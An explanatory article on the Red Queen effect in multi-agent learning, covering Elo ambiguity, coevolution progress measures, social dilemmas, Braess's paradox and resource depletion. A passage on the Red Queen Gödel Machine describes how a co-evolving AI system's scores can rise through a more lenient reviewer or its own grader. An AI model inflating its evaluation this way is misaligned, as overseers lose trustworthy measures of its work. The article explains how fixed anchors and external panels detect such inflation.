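# The Red Queen effect in multi-agent learning: does one learner's rising reward mean the team is improving?

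## What is the Red Queen effect, and what does it ask about a team?

In machine learning, the Red Queen effect is an ambiguity in any score that a learner earns against other learners. The score can change because the learner changed, the others changed, or both did, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The name comes from evolutionary biology, where Leigh Van Valen used it in 1973 for species that must keep adapting just to hold their place among other adapting species. Researchers who trained several programs together ran into the same ambiguity in the 1990s. A related problem arises when the programs are meant to work as a team, since each may get better at earning its own reward while the team does worse.

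### Learning from reward, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. No teacher supplies the correct action. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow in the long run if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

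Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, γ makes later reward count for less than immediate reward, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The proofs that these updates converge to the correct values assume a stable environment, where taking the same action in the same state always gives the same probabilities of each reward and next state.

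A second learner breaks that assumption. In their 2005 survey, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Panait and Luke divide the field by the number of learners. In team learning, one algorithm searches for the behaviour of the whole group. It can use ordinary single-agent methods, but the number of joint states grows quickly as agents are added. If each of two agents can be in any of 100 states, the pair can be in 10,000. In concurrent learning, each agent has its own learning process, which splits the large search into smaller ones. The drawback is co-adaptation. As one agent learns, it changes the problem for the others, and their adjustments may make what the first agent learned obsolete.

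Agent i's action, z_i, can be a single move or a whole learned way of behaving. The other agents' actions are z_-i, and all the actions together form the joint action z. The designer judges the team by a number, the team objective G(z), while agent i learns to increase its individual reward, r_i(z). The objective and the reward both depend on the joint action, so agent i controls only part of what determines its own reward.

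The designer has two simple choices for r_i. Suppose a group of robots collects rock samples, and G is the number it brings home. A local reward rewards each robot for the samples it carried itself. A shared reward gives every robot the same team-level amount; Panait and Luke, like other older sources, call it global reward. Local reward discourages idleness but gives a robot no reason to help another. Shared reward gives it that reason but little information about its own contribution, which is the problem of credit assignment. The better choice depends on the task. In experiments by Tucker Balch that the survey reports, local reward led to faster learning and better results in foraging, while shared reward gave better results in robot soccer.

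The rewards also determine what kind of game the agents are in. In a fully cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward, so whatever raises one agent's reward raises everyone's. In a zero-sum setting, the players' rewards add up to zero (or another constant), so one player's gain is another's loss. In mixed settings, which game theorists call general-sum, the agents' interests coincide in some situations and conflict in others. The agents may not face the kind of game the designer intended. Panait and Luke count a system as cooperative if the experimenter built it to encourage cooperation, even if the agents then fail to cooperate. They warn that a scheme for dividing credit can accidentally turn such a system into a mixed or even a competitive game.

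Game theory also offers a description of where several learners may come to rest. A joint action z is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own reward by changing alone, that is, if for every agent i and every alternative z_i′

r_i(z_i, z_-i) ≥ r_i(z_i′, z_-i).

The definition of an equilibrium does not include G, so an equilibrium can be excellent or very poor for the team. Many concurrent learning methods will converge to a poor one, because no agent can improve its own reward there by changing only its own behaviour. Panait and Luke complain that much of the literature only proved convergence to some equilibrium, when the aim should have been the best outcome for the team.

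### From Carroll's race to coupled landscapes

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can and end up where they began. The Queen explains that in her country "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place."

Van Valen borrowed the scene to explain a pattern in the fossil record. He had compiled the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, and plotted how many members of each larger group survived to a given age. The curves fell exponentially, which meant that the risk of extinction did not depend on age. If N₀ species start together and each has a constant risk λ of extinction per million years, then N₀e^(−λt) remain after t million years, and half have died out after (ln 2)/λ million years. Van Valen later summarised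 the finding in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, writing that the probability of extinction varied between groups but stayed constant within each ecologically homogeneous group, to within the error of observation.

The result was surprising because, if natural selection improves a lineage generation after generation, an old lineage should be safer than a young one. Yet mammal species today are about as likely to die out as their ancestors of 200 million years ago, according to work cited in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022). Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species. When a prey animal becomes faster, its predator needs better speed or sight, and every such improvement worsens conditions for another species. He likened the process to a zero-sum game. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman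 and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the hypothesis as the idea that species must continually evolve to survive their evolving enemies, while their average fitness stays the same.

Biologists soon disputed how general the law of constant extinction is. Solé also describes a rival account in which changes in the physical environment, such as climate, matter most over long periods and the race between species matters mainly over short ones. Research on multi-agent learning relies only on the idea that a competitor's improvement can cancel one's own, which experiments on hosts and parasites support.

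The Red Queen idea passed from palaeontology to computing through the fitness landscape, a map on which each location is a possible design of an organism and the height is its reproductive success. On a fixed landscape, evolution moves a species uphill. In 1991 Stuart Kauffman and Sönke Johnsen modelled species as strings of bits with coupled landscapes, so that when one species moved uphill, it changed the landscapes of the others. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller applied the Red Queen's name to simulated populations that affect each other this way, and they were concerned with how an experimenter could detect progress at all. The term's meaning shifted somewhat, from Van Valen's hypothesis about why species die out to a warning about how to interpret scores in learning systems.

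### A problem of measurement and a problem of incentives

Panait and Luke explain the effect with two programs that learn chess by playing each other. At first they draw most games; later the first one wins. The first program may have learned to play better, but it could also be winning because it stayed the same while the second got worse, or because both got worse and the second declined more.

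The change in an agent's reward splits into two parts, which shows what the score hides. Let z be the joint action before a period of learning and z′ the joint action after it. Then

r_i(z′) − r_i(z) = [ r_i(z_i′, z_-i) − r_i(z_i, z_-i) ] + [ r_i(z_i′, z_-i′) − r_i(z_i′, z_-i) ].

The first bracket is the effect of the agent's own change, with the others unchanged. The second is the effect of the others' change. Suppose that both chess programs start at 1500 on the Elo scale, the rating system of competitive chess, and that the first falls to 1400 and the second to 1200. The first program's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, rises from 0.50 to about 0.76. Its own change contributed about −0.14, because its expected score at 1400 against an opponent still at 1500 is 0.36. The opponent's decline contributed +0.40. A training curve would show only the sum, a gain of 0.26.

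Directly after the chess example, Panait and Luke raise what they call a related question about cooperative learning with local rewards. If each learner improves with respect to its own reward, "are there any guarantees that the entire team of agents is improving as well?" They move on to another subject without answering it.

Both difficulties arise because r_i depends on z_-i, which keeps changing, but they need different remedies. The chess problem is one of measurement between rivals. The programs may be learning well, but the observer lacks a fixed point of comparison, which an opponent that never changes would provide. The team problem is one of incentives and credit. Even if an observer could measure every agent's skill perfectly, the agents would still learn the wrong thing, because their rewards reinforce behaviour that does the group more harm than good. Better measurement would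 reveal that loss, but only a change in what the agents learn from, or in how they learn, could remove it.

Whether the team improves when each learner does depends partly on what "improves" means. If G is the sum of the individual rewards, and every reward is higher at the end of training than at the start, then G is higher too. This guarantee can fail if G differs from the sum, for instance because the designer cares about battery use and no robot's reward includes it. It can also fail if each learner improves in the sense of the first bracket, by doing better against the others as they currently are, while the second bracket cancels the gain. This second case is harder to notice in advance because every individual step of learning looks like a success.

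Three quantities therefore need separate names:

- The reward against current partners, r_i(z_i, z_-i), is what training produces and what a learning curve normally displays.
- Ability against a fixed standard is r_i(z_i, b), where b is some set of partners or opponents that stays the same throughout. It depends on the choice of b: a chess program may improve against one fixed opponent and decline against another.
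- The team objective is G(z), which concerns the joint behaviour and belongs to no single agent.

Reward, ability and the collective result can move in different directions. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) describes trees that compete for light by growing taller than their neighbours. Since the neighbours grow too, each tree on average still gathers the same amount of sunlight, so its reward is flat. Its ability has risen when measured against a fixed standard, such as the trees of a thousand generations earlier. The collective result has fallen, because the forest now uses far more material and energy on trunks to catch the same light.

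### Two robots at a narrow bridge

The survey's example of a team in this position is a pair of foraging robots, each rewarded only for how fast it gathers items. A narrow bridge lies between the items and the place where the robots must deposit them, and both robots reach it at the same moment. A robot that lets the other go first loses time, which reduces its own reward. Panait and Luke conclude that neither will give way, and they compare the situation to what social scientists describe as an act that is in no individual's interest but in everyone's collective interest.

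The original story has no numbers, but adding some makes its logic easier to check. Suppose that when two robots both give way, they hesitate briefly and lose 10 seconds each. If one pushes on while the other gives way, the first loses nothing and the second loses 25 seconds because it has to back off and wait. If both push on, they jam and lose 20 seconds each. Let a robot's reward be minus the number of seconds it loses, and let G be the sum of the two rewards.

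| | B gives way | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | A −10, B −10, G = −20 | A −25, B 0, G = −25 |
| **A pushes on** | A 0, B −25, G = −25 | A −20, B −20, G = −40 |

Both robots start by giving way. Robot A tries pushing on and its reward rises from −10 to 0, so it keeps the new behaviour, but G falls from −20 to −25. Robot B then raises its own reward from −25 to −20 by pushing on too, and G falls again, to −40. Each robot's change raised its own reward, yet the team finished at the worst of the four outcomes, which is also the only Nash equilibrium, and both robots are worse off than when they began. Splitting the change in A's reward as was done for the chess programs gives the reverse pattern. A's own change raised its reward by 10, and B's change lowered it by 20.

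Testing against a fixed partner, the remedy for the chess problem, would not have caught this. If the partner always gives way, pushing on improves robot A's result from −10 to 0. If the partner always pushes on, it improves A's result from −25 to −20. A looks more able in both tests, and the loss shows up only in G.

The outcome depends on the length of the delays. If a jam delayed each robot by 30 seconds instead of 20, a robot that met a pushing partner would do better to give way. The game would then have two equilibria, each with one robot across first and a total loss of 25 seconds. The team would lose less time than with the 20-second delay, but the robots' interests would still conflict over which should wait. Both versions are social dilemmas, because a robot gains by pushing on while the other gives way, yet both are worse off if both push on than if both give way. The 20-second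 delay makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which a robot does better to push on whatever the other does. With the 30-second delay, a robot does better to push on only if the other gives way, which makes it a game of Chicken.

The reward scheme matters as much as the bridge. If both robots receive the shared reward G instead of their local rewards, with the original costs, neither gains by pushing on while the other gives way. A robot that switches from giving way to pushing on in that case lowers its reward from −20 to −25. The only equilibrium is then for both robots to give way. With two robots and four outcomes, each robot can easily learn from the team's total how its own choice affected the result. This would be harder with a hundred robots, because the total would also reflect ninety-nine other choices.

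## Why can a learner's score rise without the learner getting better?

A score against a rival depends on the difference between two players, and the Elo system puts this into a formula. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A program's expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings. When both chess programs fell from 1500, with A dropping to 1400 and B to 1200, the 200-point gap gave A an expected score of 0.76. That score would have been the same if A had climbed to 1700 while B stayed at 1500, or if A had reached 2400 and B 2200.

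Real improvement can also leave the score flat. Suppose both programs' ratings rise from 1500 to 1800. A's expected score against B is 0.50 at both the start and the end, so a chart of its results would show no improvement. Yet the improved A would score about 0.85 per game against the original B. A's improvement raised its expected score by about 0.35, and B's improvement lowered it by the same amount.

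An observer who saw only the games between these two programs could not detect the decline from their Elo ratings. In the usual system, the winner gains the points that the loser loses, so two players who start at 1500 and play only each other always have ratings that add up to 3000. After their true strengths fell to 1400 and 1200, the ratings would settle near 1600 for A and 1400 for B. A's rating would have risen by about 100 points even though its true strength had fallen by 100.

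### Cycles and one-sided contests

Elo gives each player a single number, which works only if A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet this condition. If one player always picks rock, another paper and the third scissors, a round of games between them leaves all three with equal ratings. The formula then predicts an expected score of 0.50 for every pairing, although each result is certain.

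Learners in such a game can keep improving against each other without getting better overall. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities p_R, p_P and p_S, and a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Scissors then earns p_P − p_R per game on average. If the opponent plays paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, a learner earns an average of 0.25 per game by always playing scissors. The opponent's best reply is then rock, the learner's best reply to rock is paper, and the cycle continues.

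Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, simulated this race with two populations of 20 players. Each player's chances of choosing the three moves were whole-number percentages. In every generation, each player met all the members of the other population, and high scorers were more likely to leave offspring, some with small random changes. Over 256 generations, the populations went round the circle about once every 40 generations. The best strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, since no opponent can exploit it, but the populations kept adapting to exploit each other's temporary biases.

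In the same game, a fixed opponent can be a poor test of improvement. Every strategy earns exactly zero on average against a player that chooses each move a third of the time, so average scores against that player cannot distinguish the best strategy from the worst.

Cycles also appear in tasks that have no circular rule built in. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain how this can happen when two populations, such as predators and prey, evolve against each other. Suppose the predators use strategy A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, a close relative of B that beats A. The predators answer with D, which beats C. If B happens to beat D, the prey return to B, the predators return to A, and the sequence repeats. Simione and Nolfi call such cycling the most common outcome of competitive experiments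 up to that time and cite a natural example among side-blotched lizards.

Learning can also stall when one side is too strong. If one learner is far ahead, it wins and its opponent loses whatever either of them does, so neither can tell which changes help. Researchers call this loss of gradient. Cartlidge and Bullock call it disengagement, and they point out that there may be a good counter-strategy that the weaker side hasn't found yet.

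Under the Elo formula, a program's score barely reflects changes in its skill when its opponent is much stronger or weaker. A program that gains 50 Elo points against an equal opponent raises its expected score per game from 0.50 to 0.57. Against an opponent 800 Elo points ahead, the same gain raises it from 0.010 to 0.013, or one extra point scored in about 300 games. An algorithm that tests each new version in ten games will almost never detect that. The stronger program could also lose 50 Elo points and still score about 0.99, so its record could stay nearly perfect while it slowly gets worse.

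### Replaying old opponents

An experimenter can keep a learner's opponents fixed by saving copies of them. Cliff and Miller used this idea in the mid-1990s, when they evolved simulated pursuers and evaders controlled by neural networks. The catch rate did not show whether either side had improved, because both were changing. With saved copies, they could test a current pursuer against evaders from much earlier generations, which a biologist cannot do with real predators and prey.

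Their method, CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponents"), waits until a run is over, then pits the best pursuer of each generation against the best evader of its own generation and of every earlier one. Each result fills one cell in a triangular grid, with darker shading for a bigger win. If the pursuers have improved steadily, they beat ancient evaders by more than recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly with the opponent's age. If the run has gone in regular cycles, pursuers beat recent evaders, lose to those from some generations earlier and beat still older ones, which produces diagonal bands.

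Actual plots are seldom this tidy. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed smooth progress, four were almost uniform, and ten were irregular, tartan-like patchworks. None had regular bands. In the rock-paper-scissors simulations, the tartan pattern could come from either irregular cycles or strategies drifting at random, although some researchers had taken it as a sign of cycling. Because the two causes can't be told apart from the plot alone, Cartlidge and Bullock recommend using it alongside an analysis specific to the task, such as a record of which moves the best players favoured in each generation.

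In 1998 Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano extended the comparison forwards in time with a master tournament, in which each generation's champion meets the opposing champions of all generations. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, describe the resulting square as two CIAO triangles, one for each population, joined along the diagonal. The number of contests grows with the square of the number of generations. Miconi and Channon ran 500 generations of block-built creatures competing for control of a cube, so a full tournament would have taken 250,000 contests. They sampled about every tenth champion instead, which reduced the number to 2,500. The smaller grid still showed where a champion lost to an opponent that its own ancestor could beat.

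A learner can get better at beating past champions without getting stronger in general. Nolfi and Floreano compared ordinary coevolution with training against a "hall of fame" of earlier champions, a method proposed by Rosin and Belew. According to Miconi and Channon, the hall of fame made newer robots more reliable at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances these robots lost to robots that had evolved without it. Simione and Nolfi attribute this partly to overfitting, in which a learner fits the cases it trained on and does worse on others. Even an archive of thousands of champions may contain only a few kinds of strategy.

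### Local, historical and global progress

Thomas Miconi drew a distinction that makes sense of these results. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) adopts it as the basis for comparing training methods:

- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

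A rock-paper-scissors player that keeps answering its rival's latest move makes local progress at every switch but no global progress. The hall-of-fame robots made historical progress, but in some tests this gave them no global advantage. Researchers have to estimate global progress because nobody can list every possible opponent. They can test the learner against opponents from a separate run, which it has never met, or against opponents from later generations of the same run. Opponents from a separate run provide the stricter test, because later opponents from the same run descend from those the learner trained against.

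In 2019 Simione and Nolfi claimed the first demonstration of long-term global progress in predator and prey robots, which were simulated and controlled by neural networks. A predator scored more the sooner it touched its prey, and the prey's score was one minus the predator's. Each side had a population of 80. The new algorithm took ten robots from one side and evolved them for 100 generations against ten opponents from the other. It then tested these ten and the original 80 against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80. This usually eliminated any robot that had learned a trick that worked against its ten training opponents but made it do worse against the other 70.

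They ran the algorithm five times for 150,000 generations and compared it with two alternatives. The first was a simplified version that did less to select varied opponents and reward wins over strong ones. The second was plain coevolution, in which all the learners trained against each other, so none were left for a separate test.

The predator robots improved over the run, even though their average score against contemporary prey fell. Tested against the same opponents, the prey of generation 150,000, predators from generation 10,000 scored about 0.10 and predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.25. The prey improved more. Against the final predators, prey from generation 10,000 scored about 0.40 and the final prey scored about 0.75.

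Simione and Nolfi then measured how long such gains continued, again by testing robots against opponents from generation 150,000. Under the full algorithm, significant global progress lasted until generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. Under the simplified version, it lasted until generations 90,000 and 110,000, respectively. Plain coevolution produced no evidence of global or even historical progress, although its robots also had 150,000 generations to adapt to their rivals. Each algorithm was run only five times, so the exact generation at which progress stopped is uncertain, but the contrast with plain coevolution is large.

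The final opponents came from the same runs as the robots being tested, which makes them a weaker standard. In a further test across experiments, predators and prey from the full algorithm scored significantly better against opponents evolved by the other two methods than against opponents evolved by their own. This supports the claim that the full algorithm produced the strongest robots, though only for this one task.

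*Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, a 2025 follow-up from the same institute in Rome, tested four methods on a similar predator-prey task, each with a budget of 75 billion simulation steps. Three of them trained against archives of past champions, and the fourth was a revised form of the 2019 algorithm. The paper reports that all four led to global progress in the long term, though they differed in speed and in how often they regressed, and that the revised algorithm did best. A hall of fame can therefore support global progress. However, the follow-up also used a newer method for evolving the robots' networks, so its results do not show why the archives worked better than in 1998.

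### Frozen opponents and changing judges

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same ideas to programs written by large language models. These short programs, called warriors, compete in the game Core War, where they share one simulated memory and try to make each other crash. Instructions and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite a rival's code or its own.

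The procedure begins with one warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies candidate warriors, the simulator tests them, and the one that does best against earlier champions becomes the next champion. The full version uses all earlier champions as opponents, and shorter versions use only the most recent. During the round, a search method called MAP-Elites keeps good candidates of many types so that one early success does not displace the rest. Earlier champions never change, so any gain against them within a round comes from the new warrior's own code.

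The score used during evolution cannot track progress from round to round. In a battle with N warriors, the simulator distributes N units of fitness in total, shared at each moment among the warriors still running. As long as one warrior survives, the average score is 1, regardless of how good the warriors are. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested warriors against a separate set of 317 written by people. They defined a warrior's generality as the fraction of this set that it beats or ties in one-on-one battles.

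A preliminary experiment showed why evolved programs had to be tested against a broad set of opponents. The researchers evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. At least one of the specialists could beat or tie 283 of these warriors (96.3%), but each specialist on its own beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. Counting only wins over the intended target would have greatly overrated these programs.

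In the main experiment, 96 independent runs started from different human-written warriors, and average generality rose over the rounds, even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. Facing more past champions mainly reduced cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Extending the history from one champion to ten cut the number of cycles by 77%. The runs also converged on similar behaviour while their code remained as varied as before, though this convergence was weak and visible only across many runs.

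Digital Red Queen bases its claim of progress on results against 317 human-written programs. These results are good evidence of success against human designs, because the programs stay the same, they cover many strategies, and evolution did not select warriors by their results against the whole set. Global progress in Miconi's sense is a larger claim, because a warrior could do well against the kinds of program that people write and still lose to a kind that no person has tried.

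A learner's scores are hard to compare after its judge is replaced, just as they are after its opponent is replaced. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), agents that do a task evolve together with agents that grade their work. The system searches for better versions of the code that directs a language model. In one example, the model writes software and a reviewer agent grades it. The coding agent's marks might rise because its software improved or because a more lenient reviewer took over.

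Their remedy divides the search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer grades every coder. Meanwhile, the search develops challengers to that reviewer and scores them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known correct verdicts. A challenger can replace the current reviewer only at the end of an epoch, and only if it scores higher. The system then deletes every mark that depended on the old reviewer, since those marks would not be comparable with the new reviewer's.

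A short argument shows what the anchor guarantees. Let Q(e) be the true score of reviewer e on the anchor, and suppose that every estimated score is within η of the true one. The winning reviewer has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least that of the old reviewer. In the worst case the winner's estimate is too high by η and the old reviewer's is too low by η. Therefore

Q(e_new) ≥ Q(e_old) − 2η.

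If the scores are exact, η is zero and a new reviewer cannot do worse on the anchor set than the one it replaces. This guarantee covers only the verdicts in that set. It also assumes that the selection rule stays the same, but in some experiments new reviewers also earned credit for rejecting work that their predecessors had wrongly accepted.

For software, tests that run the code give the system a fixed standard that doesn't depend on any reviewer. On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the evolved coder passed 82.1%, against 75.0% for a coder from a similar search whose evaluator never changed. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, and the model alone passed 68.8%. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, Iacob and colleagues report a narrower lead, 71.7% to 69.9%. Neither search had access to the held-out tasks, so a lenient reviewer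 cannot explain these gains.

Scientific papers have no such test. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that they can compare paper writers directly only within an epoch, under the same frozen reviewer. To compare the final writers, they used a panel of four automated reviewers.

| Automated reviewer | Papers accepted, fixed-evaluator search | Papers accepted, co-evolved search |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt reviewer | 1% | 5% |
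| Reviewer from the earlier HyperAgents system | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Co-evolved reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

All four reviewers preferred the co-evolved writer, including the three that came from outside its own search. Its search used about five times the resources, but a version found with about equal resources still averaged 38.8%. The panel is a fixed standard for this comparison, but a doubtful measure of scientific quality, because its members accepted from 5% to 86% of the same writer's papers and no human reviewer read any of them.

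The choice of panel mattered even more for mathematical proofs. Three automated graders marked each proof out of 7. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, against 4.07 for a human-designed system for Olympiad problems and 3.73 for the prover from the fixed-evaluator search. One of the graders also came from the co-evolved search. When Iacob and colleagues left it out, the co-evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08, so the apparent lead over the human-designed system depended on the new system's own grader. The co-evolved prover still led the fixed-evaluator prover, which averaged 3.60 on the reduced panel, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because the full panel's averages had standard errors of about 0.4.

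## How can a learner's gain be the team's loss?

A fixed standard can show that a learner has truly improved, but a true improvement may still cost the other agents more than it earns. This can happen when the agents have different rewards. The rewards cannot all rise while their sum falls, so a gain for a learner can go with a loss for the team in three ways:

- One agent gains less than the others lose.
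- Each agent gains from its own change as long as the others stay the same, but every agent is worse off once all of them have changed.
- The rewards do not add up to G, so every reward can rise while G falls.

The narrow bridge illustrated the first when only one robot pushed on, and the second once both did.

When the rewards do not add up to G, the loss can be harder to notice. Suppose each of two rovers earns one point for each rock it photographs, while G is the number of different rocks the two photograph between them. At first each rover photographs three rocks on its own side of a crater, so each earns 3 and G is 6. Both then find a cluster of four rocks that is quicker to reach. Each rover now earns 4, but G falls to 4 because they photograph the same rocks.

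In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) use "world utility" for the team's objective and "private utility" for the quantity an agent tries to increase. They assume that the learning algorithms work well and ask which private utilities will produce a high world utility. Under that assumption, a poor team result is due to the rewards, so better learners would not fix it.

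### What one learning step does

A short calculation shows where the loss comes from. Let each agent's behaviour z_i be a list of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇_i r_i records how fast agent i's reward changes as each of its own numbers increases, and it points in the direction of steepest improvement. All the agents take a small step in their own best direction at the same moment, with a step size ε:

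z_i′ = z_i + ε ∇_i r_i(z).

For small steps, the change in any smooth function is roughly the sum of the changes that each agent's step would cause by itself. Each of these is the dot product of two directions: the one in which the agent moves and the one in which its move would raise the function fastest. A dot product is positive if the directions are less than 90 degrees apart and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart. Applied to agent i's reward and to the team objective, this gives

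r_i(z′) − r_i(z) ≈ ε [ |∇_i r_i|² + Σ_{j≠i} ∇_j r_i · ∇_j r_j ]

G(z′) − G(z) ≈ ε Σ_i ∇_i G · ∇_i r_i.

The squared term in the first equation is what agent i gains from its own step, and it can't be negative, so it never lowers agent i's reward. The sum after it is the effect of everyone else's steps on agent i. In that sum, ∇_j r_i is the direction in which agent j could help agent i most, and ∇_j r_j is the direction in which agent j actually moves. Their product is negative when agent j improves its own reward in a way that hurts agent i.

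The equation for G has no squared term to keep it positive. Agent i's step lowers G whenever it points more than 90 degrees away from the direction that would help the team most. If G is the sum of the rewards, agent i's contribution to the change in G becomes

ε [ |∇_i r_i|² + Σ_{k≠i} ∇_i r_k · ∇_i r_i ],

which is the agent's own gain plus the effect of its step on everyone else. The agent's reward depends on the harm it suffers, whereas its contribution to G depends on the harm it causes. An agent that causes much more harm than it suffers can therefore have a rising reward while the team declines.

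These formulas explain the mechanism better than they predict how a particular training run will go. They assume small steps and exact gradients, but real learners estimate gradients from noisy samples, and Q-learning does not follow the gradient of r_i at all.

### A prisoner's dilemma, one step at a time

The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that we can check the formulas exactly. Two agents, A and B, each cooperate or defect, and the table lists both rewards and their sum.

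| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3, G = 6 | A 0, B 4, G = 4 |
| **A defects** | A 4, B 0, G = 4 | A 1, B 1, G = 2 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting earns the defector 1 more and costs the other agent 3, so G falls by 2. If A defects with probability p and B with probability q, the average rewards are

r_A = 3 + p − 3q

r_B = 3 + q − 3p

and G = 6 − 2p − 2q.

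A's reward rises by 1 for each unit of p, so its gradient always points towards more defection, as does B's. The first formula gives a change in A's reward of ε(1 − 3) = −2ε, and the second gives a change in G of ε(−2 − 2) = −4ε. Suppose both agents start by defecting 10% of the time and ε is 0.1. After one step, both defect 20% of the time. A's reward would have risen from 2.8 to 2.9 if only A had moved, but because B moved too, A's reward fell to 2.6 and G fell from 5.6 to 5.2. Both agents continue until they always defect and earn 1 each.

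With equal step sizes, both learning curves slope downwards, so an observer would notice a problem. Unequal step sizes can hide it. Suppose A's step is 0.4 and B's is 0.1, and both again start by defecting 10% of the time. After one step, A defects half the time and B a fifth of the time. A's reward has risen from 2.8 to 2.9, but B's has fallen from 2.8 to 1.7, and G has fallen from 5.6 to 4.6. In this game, A's reward rises as long as A's steps are more than three times as large as B's, until A always defects. A's reward then falls to 1 as B continues to defect more often.

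### Four thousand drivers and a free road

In the prisoner's dilemma, one agent does large, obvious harm to another. Harm can also be spread among many agents in amounts too small for any one of them to notice. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a case in which a new road makes every journey slower. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) presents it with 4,000 drivers who all have the same start and destination.

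One route passes through town A and the other through town B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the end are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to the end and from the start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers divide evenly, because otherwise some could save time by switching routes. Each journey then takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

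Now a link opens from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can use it to take both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones, and the first to do so arrives in about 40 minutes. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, and a wide road takes 45, so the shortcut is faster however many others use it. Every driver therefore ends up taking it, and each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would take 85.

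The decline does not begin at once. The following table assumes that drivers who have not switched remain evenly divided between the old routes.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Minutes by shortcut | Minutes by an old route | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 65.0 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65.0 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80.0 |

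The first driver to switch saves 25 minutes and delays about 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in total, so the group gains 5 minutes. When 500 drivers use the shortcut, one more switch saves the driver 22.5 minutes and delays the others by the same total. After that, each switch adds more delay than it saves, and the last one saves the driver 5 minutes but delays the others by a total of 40. The shortcut is quicker for the driver who switches at every stage, so drivers can't tell from their own trips when the group begins to lose time.

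Wolpert and Tumer list Braess's paradox and the liquidity trap among the failures that good rewards should prevent. The liquidity trap is an economic problem in which behaviour that helps the whole system when some agents adopt it harms the system when all of them do. The bar problem, a standard test of reward design, also depends on congestion, because the bar is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded.

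The new link gave the drivers an extra option and took none away, yet every driver lost 15 minutes. A team of learners can likewise do worse after its designer gives them a new ability, even if each learns to use it well.

### Learning to empty the orchard

Ecologists and economists call a related failure the tragedy of the commons. People who share a pasture or fishery exhaust it because each keeps everything they take but bears only part of the damage. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) found in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that groups of learning agents can reach the same result by improving.

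In the game later known as Harvest, agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain. At each time step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of producing an apple if there are more than four others within two squares, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and 0% if there are none. An agent that reduces an empty spot's neighbouring apples from three to two gains one apple, but the spot will then take five times as long on average to produce another if its surroundings stay the same. This affects everyone who harvests nearby.

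Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent receives any direct reward or penalty for this. Each agent learns separately with a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate the values.

On a small map, a single agent learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. Groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, apples remained plentiful. The agents moved at random at first and gradually learned to head for the densest areas. Their total harvest in this phase was already close to the highest it would reach.

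Then they learned to harvest apples so fast that the supply could not recover, and the total harvest collapsed. At the low point, around episode 1,500, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. In a recording from the worst period, the apples were gone about halfway through the episode.

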